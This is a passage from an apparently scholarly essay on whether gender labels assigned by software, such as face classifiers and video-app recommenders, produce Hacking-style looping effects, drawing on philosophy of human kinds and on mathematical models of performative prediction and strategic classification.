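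Cooper also distinguishes two ways in which ideas can change something. A woman who sees pictures of an ideal figure, decides she is too fat and loses weight has really changed. A photograph of the first Miss World may look plump to viewers today, but only its relation to their standards has changed. Cooper uses this contrast to argue that a kind can depend on ideas and still be objective. It is also a useful test for gender labels. If a classifier labels a man's photograph "female" and, after an update, labels it "male", only the label has changed. If he grew a beard because the first label bothered him, he would have changed, and only this sort of change counts as the fourth of the five links.

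In *Interactive Kinds*, Khalidi (2010) develops the comparison with animals into a general account of looping. People introduce a concept and a label, classify some individuals under it and treat them accordingly. Those individuals conform to the classification or resist it, and gain or lose properties in the process. If the changes are large enough, the classifiers revise the concept or their beliefs about it. Khalidi finds this sequence in the domestication of dogs. People picked out the tamer wolves, bred and trained them, and eventually needed new names for the species and its breeds. Khalidi concludes that a loop does not require the individuals classified to be aware of the label, which matters for labels people never see.

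Khalidi counts even a change of membership as a revision of a category, though a minor one. If some people labelled child abusers reject the label and change their behaviour, they leave the category, and its extension (the set of people it covers) changes. By this standard, loops would be very easy to find in records of gender. A person who has the entry on a birth certificate changed from F to M moves from one category to the other, but the registry still has the same two categories with the same meanings. Such a correction does not by itself amount to the fifth link.

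A kind can be real even if a label helped to create it. Khalidi's example is roentgenium, a chemical element that physicists made by fusing bismuth and nickel. Its atoms are real, although they came into existence because people conceived of the element and acted on the idea. Likewise, if classifications helped to produce some of the differences between women and men, those differences would still be real and could still affect people's pay, health and safety.

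Hacking eventually gave up the contrast between natural and human kinds that Cooper had attacked. In a footnote to the 2007 lecture, he called Cooper's paper astute but said it did not reach "the root of the evil". By then he thought philosophers could not define natural kinds clearly enough to say whether human kinds were different from them. In another footnote he withdrew "interactive kinds", his 1999 name for the supposed class of kinds whose members react to being classified: "Interaction, yes, but interactive kinds as a distinct class, no." On this later view, one can ask only whether a given classification, used by a given organisation, has interacted with the people it covers, not whether gender belongs to a special class of looping kinds.

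### Doing something without a word for it

Cooper also objects to Hacking's use of Anscombe to argue that new descriptions make new intentional actions possible. Cooper thinks Hacking misread the phrase "under a description", which in Anscombe's work meant "in a certain respect". Ug, an imaginary caveman living before language, can bang flints together to make a fire and not to make a noise, even though nobody has a word for either. If it is cold and he smiles when someone brings wood, we can tell that he intended to make a fire.

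Cooper allows an exception for acts such as marrying and promising, which a person performs partly by saying certain words. Registering as a third gender on a passport form is one of these exceptions, but living as neither a man nor a woman is not. Someone could have dressed and behaved so as to be taken for neither long before there was a word for it. Cooper agrees that words can influence what people do. Few people would think of writing a limerick if nobody had written one before, but this influence is causal and does not determine what is logically possible.

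In *Kind Behaving Badly*, Allen rejects the caveman as a counterexample and argues that intentional action does require classification, though not necessarily in words. Even if Allen is right, people may not have needed a particular label on a form or screen, since they might have classified themselves in some other way.

### If the category is biological

Tsou bases his HIV example on a general account of biological kinds. Members of such a kind share properties that occur together for a reason, and at least some of these are biological properties of the members themselves. Such kinds support reliable predictions. For example, infants with phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder, do better on a low-phenylalanine diet whatever anyone thinks of the diagnosis. Categories such as "widow" and "policeman", at the other extreme, rest on social conventions. Tsou expects loops mainly in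 classifications whose typical signs depend heavily on social mechanisms, such as imitating a stereotype or adopting a role.

Tsou does not discuss sex or gender, though he lists puberty among the classifications based on natural properties. His argument seems to apply directly to sex as a set of bodily features. Parents who treat a child as a girl may affect her confidence, hobbies and choice of career, but they do not alter her chromosomes, so these effects give doctors no reason to redefine "female".

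This argument has a gap, however. Tsou concentrates on cases in which people change so much that the old description no longer fits them, but people can also change a classification by objecting to it. If intersex people organised and persuaded doctors to adopt different criteria for recording sex, their response to the old criteria would have caused the revision, even though their bodies had not changed. Hacking's example of gay pride is a case of this kind. A biological basis therefore protects a category from the first kind of revision but not from revision under political pressure.

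Some philosophers hold that "woman" and "man" are biological terms. Alex Byrne, for example, has defended the definition of a woman as an adult human female. On this view, labelling by software could not change what makes someone a woman or a man. Beliefs about women could still loop, since on Tsou's account a loop can revise the stereotype attached to a classification. A newer category such as "non-binary" could loop as well, because a biological definition of "woman" does not settle how people come to understand themselves as neither women nor men.

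### If the category is social

Feminist philosophers have given several other accounts, which Hacking sorts by how radical they are. Sally Haslanger defines gender by a broad network of social relations, not by anatomy alone. Naomi Scheman treats it as a category that serves the interests of some members of society, often without their knowing it. Judith Butler holds that people become gendered through what they do, and suggests that sex may be as much a cultural construction as gender. Monique Wittig wanted to overthrow all sexual and gender categories. If Butler is right about sex, Tsou's argument can no longer start from a category of sex that is independent of how people classify bodies.

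These accounts make gender much more exposed to feedback. If being a woman consists partly in how others treat someone, a change in that treatment itself changes what being a woman is. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) reports the view of Ásta, another philosopher of gender, that people acquire the social position that goes with a sex only if others take them to be of that sex, and that they may acquire it even if the others are wrong. This fits automatic gender recognition well, because the label depends on appearance and an operator may act on it whether or not it is right.

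Another view, held by Quaresmini and Zanotti, is that gender is a matter of self-identification. If so, a loop could occur through changes in vocabulary. Suppose a survey includes a blank line for gender, many respondents write in a word they have recently met, and the designers add it as an option next time. More respondents would then see the word, and some might adopt it. The designers would have revised their categories because of what people had come to call themselves, which is the fifth link, but the earlier links would still need evidence.

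Whether gender can loop therefore depends partly on what a given label is meant to record. A clinic may use "male" and "female" to record anatomy, a census to record identity, and a shop's camera to record appearance. Evidence that one of these classifications has changed is not evidence about the other two.

### A label that people grow into

Hacking mostly studied cases in which people outgrew their classification. Laimann argues that the opposite also happens and that women and men are the best example. In what Laimann calls stabilising feedback, a label strengthens the traits that people already associate with it, and observers then take those traits as proof that the label was right. For example, a society that believes women and men differ by nature in character and ability brings up girls and boys accordingly and arranges its institutions to match. The children develop traits that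 suit their circumstances, and scientists who find the resulting differences report them as natural, which strengthens the original belief.

Laimann presents this as a process "we can imagine", without establishing how large its effects are. The social psychology research Laimann cites supports a more modest claim, that biology alone cannot explain the psychological differences between women and men. But the argument identifies a serious problem for anyone who looks for loops by looking for revisions. Investigators can notice a mismatch when people stop fitting a label, but there is no mismatch to notice when people have grown into it.

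Laimann divides categories like "man" and "woman" into two parts to explain why such effects are easy to miss. The base kind consists of people with the category's defining properties, here those of sex. The status kind consists of people who occupy the social position that comes with being recognised as a member, here gender. Researchers who study only the base will look to brains or hormones to explain any difference and overlook the effects of status. The same can happen with non-biological categories. Studies of why unemployed people have worse health concentrated on lost income and lack of routine, which come from being out of work, and paid little attention to stigma, which comes from how others regard the unemployed.

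Kinds with this double structure are often what Laimann calls "capricious". Their members behave in ways that existing theories do not predict, because the status varies from place to place, changes over time and affects people through several mechanisms at once. Laimann takes a list of these mechanisms from the philosopher Ron Mallon: people may deliberately change what they do, respond automatically, or adapt to surroundings that others have built around the category. The mechanisms can work against each other. For example, someone with a criminal record may resolve to obey the law but then find that few employers will hire them.

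Mallon expects feedback to stabilise human categories more often than it disrupts them. Laws, buildings and habits can embed a social role so deeply that people keep filling it even after they learn it has social causes. Separate changing rooms and clothing departments would be examples for gender. If Mallon is right, classificatory feedback from gender labels could be common while revisions to the labels are rare.

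### Whether the label seems to fit

Vesterinen (2020) draws a similar distinction in *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect* and says more about what determines the direction of the feedback. Congruent feedback keeps a classification matched to the people it describes, typically because those people find the label natural and meaningful. Feedback is incongruent when it weakens that match, often because they find the label alien or insulting. Closely related labels can produce opposite reactions. Vesterinen cites research from 1987 in which people with anorexia tended to deny their label vigorously, while people with bulimia found theirs more natural.

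This suggests that correct and incorrect gender labels may have quite different effects. A woman whom a classifier labels "female" may not notice, or may feel slightly confirmed. A trans man who gets the same label may object, avoid the system or change how he dresses. Vesterinen also distinguishes reactions to the status of a label from changes in the trait it is meant to identify. Hacking suggested that people with schizophrenia stopped reporting hallucinations once these became important to the diagnosis, but people can stop reporting hallucinations while still having them. Similarly, a trans man who dresses more conventionally to get through an automated passport gate has changed his behaviour in response to the classifier, but his gender identity may be unchanged.

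Psychologists have begun to use a comparable pair of terms. According to *Looping effects in psychology* (2025), a London School of Economics news item, Alex Gillespie and Brady Wagoner distinguish weakening from strengthening effects of psychological theories on the people those theories describe.

Laimann and Vesterinen disagree about how much investigators can learn about looping effects. Laimann thinks the mechanisms are often too tangled to support predictions in new settings. Vesterinen replies that an explanation can be good within limits, provided that it tells us how people would have behaved under a different classification. He illustrates this by comparing people with schizophrenia in the United States, India and Ghana. The American patients heard exceptionally harsh voices, while the voices heard by patients in India and Ghana could be playful or offer guidance. Patients and families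 in India and Ghana rarely knew or remembered the diagnosis, so Vesterinen suggests that the grim expectations attached to it in America may make the voices worse. The three countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the label's effect. But he has identified the right kind of evidence, a difference in outcome between people who received a label and similar people who did not.

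Software complicates the distinction between stabilising a category and revising it. Suppose an advertising system shows cookery videos mainly to people it has labelled female. Those people then watch more cookery videos, and at the next update the model gives cookery more weight as a sign of being female. The label has changed people's behaviour, which has changed the criteria for the label. If people could also learn how the system had labelled them, all the conditions for a looping effect could be met, even though the revision strengthens the stereotype. A psychiatrist whose patients conform to a diagnosis can leave the manual as it is, but a company that regularly refits its model revises the criteria even when people conform to them.

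### What evidence about gender labels has to show

Parents, teachers, doctors and strangers have labelled an adult by gender for decades before software does. A study that finds differences between women and men therefore provides almost no evidence about the software's effect. Investigators need to compare people who received a particular label with similar people who received another label or none. They also need to record whether the label matched each person's own account of their gender, because Vesterinen's distinction implies that people may react in opposite directions.

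Averages can hide such reactions. Suppose a classifier labels 200 women "male", and in response 60 dress in a more feminine way, 60 dress in a less feminine way and 80 don't change. If the changes are equal in size, the average change is zero, even though the label affected 120 people. This would be substantial classificatory feedback, but by Tsou's standard it would be unlikely to produce a loop, because the women did not all change in the same way. They could still force a revision by complaining together.

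Whether the category can be revised also depends on who controls it. An engineer who retrains a face classifier on newer photographs may change which faces it labels "female", but someone with authority over the product has to decide to add a label or withdraw the feature.

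## Whether a label can change someone who never sees it

In Hacking's main examples, people know how others have classified them. Patients with multiple personality heard the diagnosis from their therapists, and the adults who widened the category of autism had read about it. People who use a website or an app often do not know how it has classified them, because a company that infers their gender need not show them the result. A woman cannot adopt, resent or campaign against a label she does not know she has. The label may still affect what she sees and what companies offer or refuse her.

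### Two routes from a label to a person

A label can affect someone through self-understanding, when the person learns of it, comes to identify with it or rejects it, and acts accordingly. This route depends on the third of the five links. A label can also affect someone through treatment, when other people or software act differently towards the person, who adapts to the change without finding out what caused it.

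Suppose a recruitment site shows an engineering job mainly to users it has labelled male. A qualified woman labelled female never sees the advertisement and stays in her current job. Five years later, her skills and income may differ from those of an equally qualified woman whom the site mislabelled as male. She could have asked the employer why if it had turned her down in person, but she does not know that she missed an advertisement.

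The two routes can also overlap, since a man who keeps getting advertisements for maternity clothes may guess that some company has labelled him a woman. Awareness of a label therefore ranges from reading it on a settings page, to guessing it, to noticing nothing.

### Hacking's reply about microbes

The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in 1986 that microbes loop too. Doctors classify them as harmful and attack them with drugs, the microbes mutate, and scientists have to revise their classifications. Hacking replied in 1999 that microbes do not change as a result of being "aware of what we are doing to them", which makes awareness the difference between a patient and a microbe.

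Other passages from Hacking that Khalidi collects are less strict. In the same 1999 book, Hacking describes the classifications that interest him as those that change people "when known by people or by those around them". He adds that he does not want to "overemphasize the awareness of an individual". His example is refugee women who speak no English, who may still acquire the characteristics of women refugees because officials classify them that way. In 1995 he had made a similar allowance for infants, who cannot respond to a diagnosis, though their families can. Together, these passages require that someone close to the person knows the label, but not necessarily the person.

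Hidden gender labels may fail even this weaker condition. When a child has a diagnosis, parents and teachers usually know about it and change their behaviour because of it. But nobody in an app user's life knows what gender the app has inferred, and perhaps no employee of the company ever looks at that user's record.

Allen explains why awareness might matter so much. People who know they belong to a kind can be wrong about which of its typical features they have. In one of Allen's examples, an autistic woman keeps to a strict routine because she has read that autistic people need one, although changing it would not distress her. She behaves differently both from someone who needs the routine and from someone who knows she does not. If many people made the same mistake, experts might revise their description of autism to fit. People can also pretend, as some autistic girls do when they hide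 their traits at school. Psychiatrists have since amended the diagnostic criteria to allow for this. By contrast, a 4 kg table behaves the same way even if someone believes it weighs 5 kg.

Allen argues that awareness makes additional kinds of feedback possible, not that every loop needs it. A child who does not speak may not understand a diagnosis of autism but may still change because the diagnosis leads to a place at a special school. Allen's argument seems right for gender labels. Someone who knows that a camera will read them as male can dress to change the result, or can wrongly conclude that they must look masculine. Neither reaction is possible for someone who does not know that the camera assigns a gender.

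### Loops without awareness

Khalidi argues that looping does not require awareness, partly by considering what kind of awareness it could require. Knowledge of the diagnosis and the theory behind it is not necessary, because some of the patients Hacking describes took on new personalities without explicitly knowing either. A sense of being treated in a certain way is not unique to humans, since dogs have it too when people train them. Requiring somebody else to be aware of the classification is trivial, since someone has to do the classifying.

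Hacking could also have replied with his remark about the tuberculosis vaccine, "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words", meaning that how we describe the bacilli does nothing to them. Khalidi answers that the same is true of people, since inventing a word rarely changes anyone until others use it to decide whom to treat, teach, arrest or avoid. If he is right, others treat people according to the label in nearly all of Hacking's cases, and self-understanding often accompanies that treatment.

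In Khalidi's view, awareness makes the feedback faster. People who know what others are doing to them can respond within months, while selective breeding takes generations. Software weakens this contrast, because a company can refit its model every night and change what it shows millions of people the next morning. A hidden label could therefore produce feedback quickly even though the people it describes are unaware of it.

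Drabek (2010), in *Interactive Classification and Practice in the Social Sciences*, objects that Hacking's reply about microbes changes the subject, because Hacking had promised to distinguish two ways of classifying but defended the distinction with a fact about the things classified. Drabek also uses autism as a counterexample, arguing that medical research does not support the view that autistic people can become aware of their classification. That claim is too strong, given the autistic adults in Hacking's account, though it may hold for some young children.

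Drabek's paper is more useful on people who conform without reflecting. A classification can change a society's habits and expectations, which people then absorb as they grow up. Drabek's example is homosexuality. People learn expected ways of behaving along with the word, and they can follow or react against them without ever asking whether the word applies to them.

Drabek illustrates this kind of conformity with a labourer whose income rises from $20,000 to $28,000 a year and who then buys sixty loaves of bread instead of fifty. The labourer has never thought about "marginal value", the economist's term for the extra $8,000, but Drabek holds that such actions "embody the classifications". The example doesn't show that the classification affected the labourer, because the money caused the extra purchases and they would have been the same if no economist had coined the term. Similarly, a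 woman's browsing may match an advertiser's profile of women even though the profile has not affected her.

The social norms Drabek describes are also public, and people pick them up by watching each other. Nobody can conform to a hidden label in a company's database by imitating others. Such a label could affect someone in the way Drabek describes only indirectly, by determining which public norms that person sees most often.

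### Accounts written for algorithms

Several writers have since described how people and software affect each other, without starting from a diagnosis that someone receives. To compare their accounts, suppose that Robin, a 19-year-old woman, joins a video app and first watches football highlights and a laptop repair. The app infers that she is male but doesn't display this anywhere. It fills her feed with weight training and leaves out the sewing videos it would have shown her if it had labelled her female. Six months later, Robin lifts weights three times a week and has never tried sewing, unaware that a label affected which videos she saw.

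Cheney-Lippold calls this sort of influence "soft biopolitics". Biopolitics is Michel Foucault's term for governing a population through measured categories, such as birth rates and life expectancy. Cheney-Lippold considers the online version soft because it works by suggestion. The app offers Robin what fits its current definition of "male" without forbidding her to sew. The theory covers the first and second links, and the fifth to the extent that the criteria for "male" keep changing. It assumes the fourth link, since Cheney-Lippold argues from how such systems work and does not measure how far suggestions change their users. In a later book, quoted in Kőszeghy's *Mindless Scrolls* (2024), Cheney-Lippold remarks that someone moving between websites might go from 92 per cent "male" to 88 per cent within seconds, which is a change in the score without a change in the person.

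*Mindless Scrolls*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, begins its discussion of such categories with one that Google had applied to its author, Kőszeghy. Google's advertising settings wrongly listed Kőszeghy as "Married". Google's stated reason was that Kőszeghy's activity resembled that of people who had told Google they were married. While Kőszeghy was writing the chapter, the entry changed to "In a Relationship" and back.

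Kőszeghy attributes to the philosopher John Searle the view that a marriage exists because people collectively recognise it as one. The category "Google-Married" rests on data and code instead, so it would work the same way if no user had ever heard of it. Kőszeghy calls such categories "modulatory algorithmic kinds". Software builds them from large amounts of detailed behavioural data and keeps adjusting them. A person can move in or out as their data changes, and in systems that learn, the rules for membership change too. Kőszeghy counts these categories as kinds because their members have enough in common to support predictions, and as social partly because they affect whole groups.

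Kőszeghy applies Hacking's two sentences about multiple personality. There were no Google-Married people in 1950 and there are many today, so the counterpart of sentence A is true. But the counterpart of sentence B is false, because being Google-Married is still "not a way to be a person". Nobody experiences life as a Google-Married person or deals with friends and employers as one. Similarly, Robin belongs to the category of users the app treats as male, and the category has real effects on her feed, but she does not live as a member of it.

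The second half of the thesis is about nudging, which means steering people's choices by arranging what they come across. Foucault held that power can produce subjects, roughly people who come to understand and govern themselves by a norm. Kőszeghy argues that algorithmic nudging can work without producing such subjects, and that some of it requires no intentional action from the person it steers. The account therefore covers the first and second links, the behavioural part of the fourth, and the revision of criteria in the fifth, but treats the third as unnecessary.

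This fits Robin's first evening on the app, when she lets one video run into the next, better than it fits the later months. By then she plans her training, pays for a gym and can say why she goes, so she is acting intentionally, under descriptions such as "getting stronger". The label "male" is not among these descriptions, but she may have got them from videos the app chose because of that label. A hidden label can thus affect someone's self-understanding by changing how she is treated, although she does not come to understand herself in the label's terms.

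Kőszeghy also discusses a study that complicates the first link. Researchers used software to sort more than 10,000 Twitter users into twenty clusters by their choice of words, without giving it anyone's gender. Some clusters were strongly skewed towards one gender. Robin's app could work the same way and put her in a cluster that happens to contain mostly men. The app would not have labelled her by gender, but her feed might be the same as if it had, in which case nobody could tell the difference by looking at the feed.

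Baumer, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Subjectivities*, question the boundary between person and system more than Kőszeghy does. They argue that people and algorithms continually shape what each other is, through inferences, through ties to institutions and other people, and through the assumptions about human beings that engineers build into a system. They reject the idea that a person is already fully formed before using software. They do not use "subjectivities" to mean people's inner ideas of themselves.

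One of their cases uses 31,976 posts from blogs by parents of autistic children. Two of the researchers ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and found one topic whose posts mostly criticised changes to the official criteria for autism. The program assigned 57.8% of one post to this topic. That post was just a copy of the older criteria, under a title asking whether the writer's child really had autism. The writer could have been angry, confused or looking for advice, but a reader who has seen the program's output will expect a critic before reading the post, whether or not the writer knows about any of this.

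The program has labelled the writer and changed how a reader approaches the post, which covers the first two of the five links. Baumer and colleagues also note that such models change as new data comes in, which could contribute to the fifth. The fourth link is harder to find in their account. If a person is partly made up of relations with software, then Robin changed as soon as the app began to treat her as male, whatever she went on to do. That may be a defensible view of what persons are, but it makes the fourth link true by definition, so an experiment could not test it.

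Sociology offers a better explanation of how Robin could change. In *Loops, ladders and links*, Fourcade and Johns (2020) argue that social learning and machine learning reinforce each other. Social learning is how people pick up habits, tastes and ways of speaking from those around them, only partly through conscious decisions. Children, for example, learn to talk by trying things out and imitating their families. Robin, who watches weightlifters every day, may pick up their diet, clothes and vocabulary in a similar way. The app then learns from her clicks. This account covers the second, fourth and fifth links and explains how the fourth could occur without the third.

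Fourcade and Johns also describe a route that does involve awareness. They argue that feedback from algorithms accustoms a user "to search for herself in the data", looking at her past behaviour to decide what to do next. Robin might scroll through her recommendations and conclude that she is a sporty person, which would be a partial form of the third link. She would have learned something about how the app represents her, but not that it has classified her as male. Fourcade and Johns argue from examples and earlier social theory and don't compare users who received different recommendations, so the mechanism is plausible but they haven't measured its effect.

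### Whether Robin's case is a looping effect

If many women in Robin's position take up weight training because of their feeds, the next update may change what the app counts as evidence of being male, as in the example of the cookery videos. By Khalidi's standard this is a complete loop, and nobody in it had to know about the label.

This still differs from the process Hacking described. The multiples of the 1980s thought of themselves as multiples, while Robin thinks of herself as a woman who lifts weights. The app has not created a new way to be a person, or made her a man in her own eyes or anyone else's. Hidden labels do not make up people, though they can produce classificatory feedback and can complete the circle if a company retrains its model on the results.

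Whether people know their label affects who can revise the category. Those who know it can object together, as gay activists did, and demand a category that does not yet exist. Those who do not know it can only supply data, from which the company cannot learn that two labels are too few. A journalist or auditor who discovered the labels could demand a new category on their behalf. The fifth link would still be missing, because the company would be responding to the outsider's objection, not to a change in the people it had labelled.

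The two routes also call for different evidence. Interviews can explore how people understand themselves, but they are poorly suited to isolating the effect of how they are treated, because asking Robin how she feels about her label tells her that she has one.

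## Mathematical models of predictions that change people

A label can change how others treat someone even if that person never sees it, and a company can then retrain its software on the results. Computer scientists have modelled this feedback loop mathematically. Their models show what would follow if gender labels changed people, including whether the software would eventually stop changing with repeated retraining, but they cannot establish that the labels do change people.

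Economists encountered the problem first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a public forecast could still come true. Suppose a forecast of a candidate's vote share sways some voters. If the result varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast between 0% and 100% equals the result it produces.

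### Models that change their own data

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed population. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption. They write θ for a model's adjustable numbers, such as the feature weights in a face classifier. Once a company deploys the model, people respond, and the population becomes D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using that particular model. A loss function, ℓ(*z*; θ), measures how badly the model does on one person's record, *z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the population that the model has helped to produce:

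PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

When the company retrains, it collects data from D(θ) and fits the model with the lowest loss on that data. Deploying this model shifts the population again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the population it produced gives back the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data the company collects there give it no reason to doubt the model.

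Suppose an app predicts what share of the videos watched by users it labels "female" will be about cookery, and fills their feeds to match. If it predicted 0%, cookery would still make up 20% of their viewing, and every 10 points added to the prediction add 5 points to that share. The first model predicts 20%, so cookery makes up 30% of their viewing. The company retrains the model to predict 30%, and the share rises to 35%. The next two predictions are 35% and 37.5%, and the sequence approaches 40%. At 40%, the prediction is exactly right, although half of the cookery viewing occurs only because of the prediction.

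### When retraining settles down

Retraining settles in this example because the users respond less strongly than the prediction changes. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this, using three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity of the population, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in θ.
- β, the smoothness of the loss, limits how fast its slope can change as the data or the model changes.
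- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is its minimum curvature. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a shift in the data moves the best model.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if εβ/γ is less than 1, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most that ratio. In the cookery example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal and the ratio is 0.5, so the prediction's distance from 40% halves each round, from 20 percentage points to 10, 5 and 2.5.

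If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that finding a stable point can then be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method.

Thresholds cause another problem, because a tiny change in the model can have a large effect on someone near the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that such jumps are common. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin the actual likelihood of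 graduating jumps at that cutoff. Farina and Perdomo prove that a company can still reach a weaker kind of stability, however people respond, if it keeps its successive models and picks among them at random.

A stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If the chance of heads is 70%, plus one percentage point for every ten by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the stable model predicts about 72.2%, which is then the true chance. A model that predicts 75% raises the true chance only to 72.5%, but its loss is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

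If the coin is a user's decision to click on a stereotypically feminine video, the company does better by making the user more stereotyped. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning what people are already like. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Stability therefore means only that the company has no reason to retrain, and it can leave users worse off and predictions less accurate.

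### Changing the record or changing the facts

People can also change their data on purpose. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which Jury publishes a classifier and Contestant, who knows how it works, may alter some features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so an alteration that secures acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2. Jury tries to match the true label, which the alteration does not affect. Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, in which people's features change but their outcomes stay the same.

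In other cases the prediction changes the outcome. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a Bavarian job centre that assigns training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the training improves their chances of finding work. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such predictions self-negating. Their example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a model's prediction that a patient will die, which leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

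Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish "gaming", which changes only the prediction, from "improvement", which also changes what the model is trying to predict. They imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If contributing is only a sign of existing skill, the extra contributions are gaming. The applicants do the same thing in both cases, so to tell gaming from improvement the company has to know whether contributing makes people better programmers.

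The distinction between gaming and improvement fits gender badly. Suppose an app labels a woman male, and she follows knitting accounts until the label changes to "female". Her gender has not changed, so by Miller and colleagues' definition she has gamed the classifier, although she has corrected its mistake. The same can be true of people who alter their appearance for a face classifier. The game between Jury and Contestant also assumes that everyone wants the same label. "Improvement" would mean that someone's response to the label had changed their gender. That is an odd thing to call an improvement, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect it.

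### A feed that moves two users apart

A numerical example shows the difference between a changed record and a changed person. Suppose an app infers gender from the share of "women's" content in a user's feed, with a threshold of 50%. Ana and Bea are both women with similar tastes, but by chance Ana's share is 55% and Bea's is 45%, so the app labels Ana female and Bea male. In each round, it moves Ana's share a fifth of the remaining way to 100% and Bea's a fifth of the remaining way to 0%. It also calculates a score for "female" with the logistic formula used for face classifiers, where *z* is ten times the difference between the share and one half, and is negative when the share is below one half.

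| Round | Ana's feed | Ana's score | Bea's feed | Bea's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% | 0.62 | 45.0% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 64.0% | 0.80 | 36.0% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 71.2% | 0.89 | 28.8% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 77.0% | 0.94 | 23.0% | 0.06 |

After three rounds, the gap between the feeds has grown from 10 points to 54. Neither woman thinks of herself any differently, and the app is still wrong about Bea, now with apparently higher confidence. Someone who saw only the scores might mistakenly think the app had become better at telling women from men.

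If the company retrains on its own labels, it will not discover the mistake. Any threshold between 23% and 77% now reproduces both labels, so the old threshold of 50% is stable. To discover the mistake, the company would need outside information, such as Bea's answer to a survey. The result also depends heavily on the starting threshold. At 56%, the app would have labelled Ana male too, and after three rounds her feed would be at 28% instead of 77%.

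Each round of this feed starts where the last one ended, so earlier rounds affect later ones. Perdomo and colleagues' basic theory leaves out this effect, because it assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same population. Later versions, including Farina and Perdomo's, allow the population to depend on every model deployed so far.

### Five places where a decision can feed back

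*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops into five types by the part of the system that a decision affects. Bea's case could involve any of them.

| Loop | What the decision changes | How it could happen to Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | She gets bored and closes her account |
| Individual | The person's relevant characteristics | She comes to prefer what the app shows her |
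| Feature | The record of the person | Her record fills with "men's" content, but her tastes stay the same |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | She clicks on a video because it is at the top, without liking it more |
| Model | Which examples enter the training data | The app learns her reactions only to videos it chose to show her |

As described above, the example is a feature loop. Pagan and colleagues note that a recommender can change someone's viewing record in this way whether or not it affects their interests. But the table of scores would look the same if the women's tastes had moved by a fifth of the remaining distance each round, which would make it an individual loop. The company cannot distinguish the two from the app's data alone. To find out, it could ask the women what they like, or let them choose from videos that it had not selected by gender.

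Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop for a recommender with a threshold of 0.5. In the individual loop, users' interests moved part of the way towards whatever the system recommended, and the population polarised. In the feature loop, the system began by underestimating one group's interest in an item, but the error shrank almost to nothing as new data came in. The feature loop in Bea's feed had the opposite effect because her app measures a feed that it fills itself, while the simulated recommender recorded how often users clicked on the item when it was recommended, which reveals their taste. A feature loop can therefore correct a label or entrench it depending on what the system records, which an engineer may regard as a detail.

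The sampling loop is especially worrying for people whom none of the labels fit. In the simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. Something similar could happen if non-binary people left a service that kept mislabelling them, and its measured accuracy would then rise. In the earlier example of 10,000 people and two labels, accuracy would rise from 97.02% to 98% if the 100 people without a correct label left.

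### A fixed set of labels

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Hacking's 1995 paper in their closing discussion, where they write that looping effects also arise in machine learning but that their theory does not adequately capture them. They do not explain why at length, but their definitions suggest a reason. Whoever sets up the problem first chooses the set of possible outcomes, for example "male" and "female". Retraining can change θ, and D(θ) can shift in response, but the set of outcomes stays the same, so the theory cannot represent people inventing or abandoning a category.

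Users who organise to protest through their data are also limited to the labels that a company already uses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a small group of users can control a classifier by adding a rare signal to their data and pairing it with one of those labels. If the group makes up a fraction α of users and the signal otherwise occurs with frequency ξ, the tactic succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α, provided that the company fits the best possible classifier to its data. Suppose 1% of an app's users follow an obscure account and register as female, and only 0.1% of other users would follow it anyway. The classifier will then label someone who follows the account "female" at least 90% of the time.

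Of the five links, these models represent the assignment of a label, the treatment that follows, changes in behaviour, and the retraining part of the fifth link. They do not represent the third link separately. D(θ) captures changes in the data whatever the mechanism, so it does not distinguish cases where people learned of their label from cases where they did not. The models therefore leave open whether looping requires awareness. Strategic classification is more specific because it assumes that people know how the classifier works.

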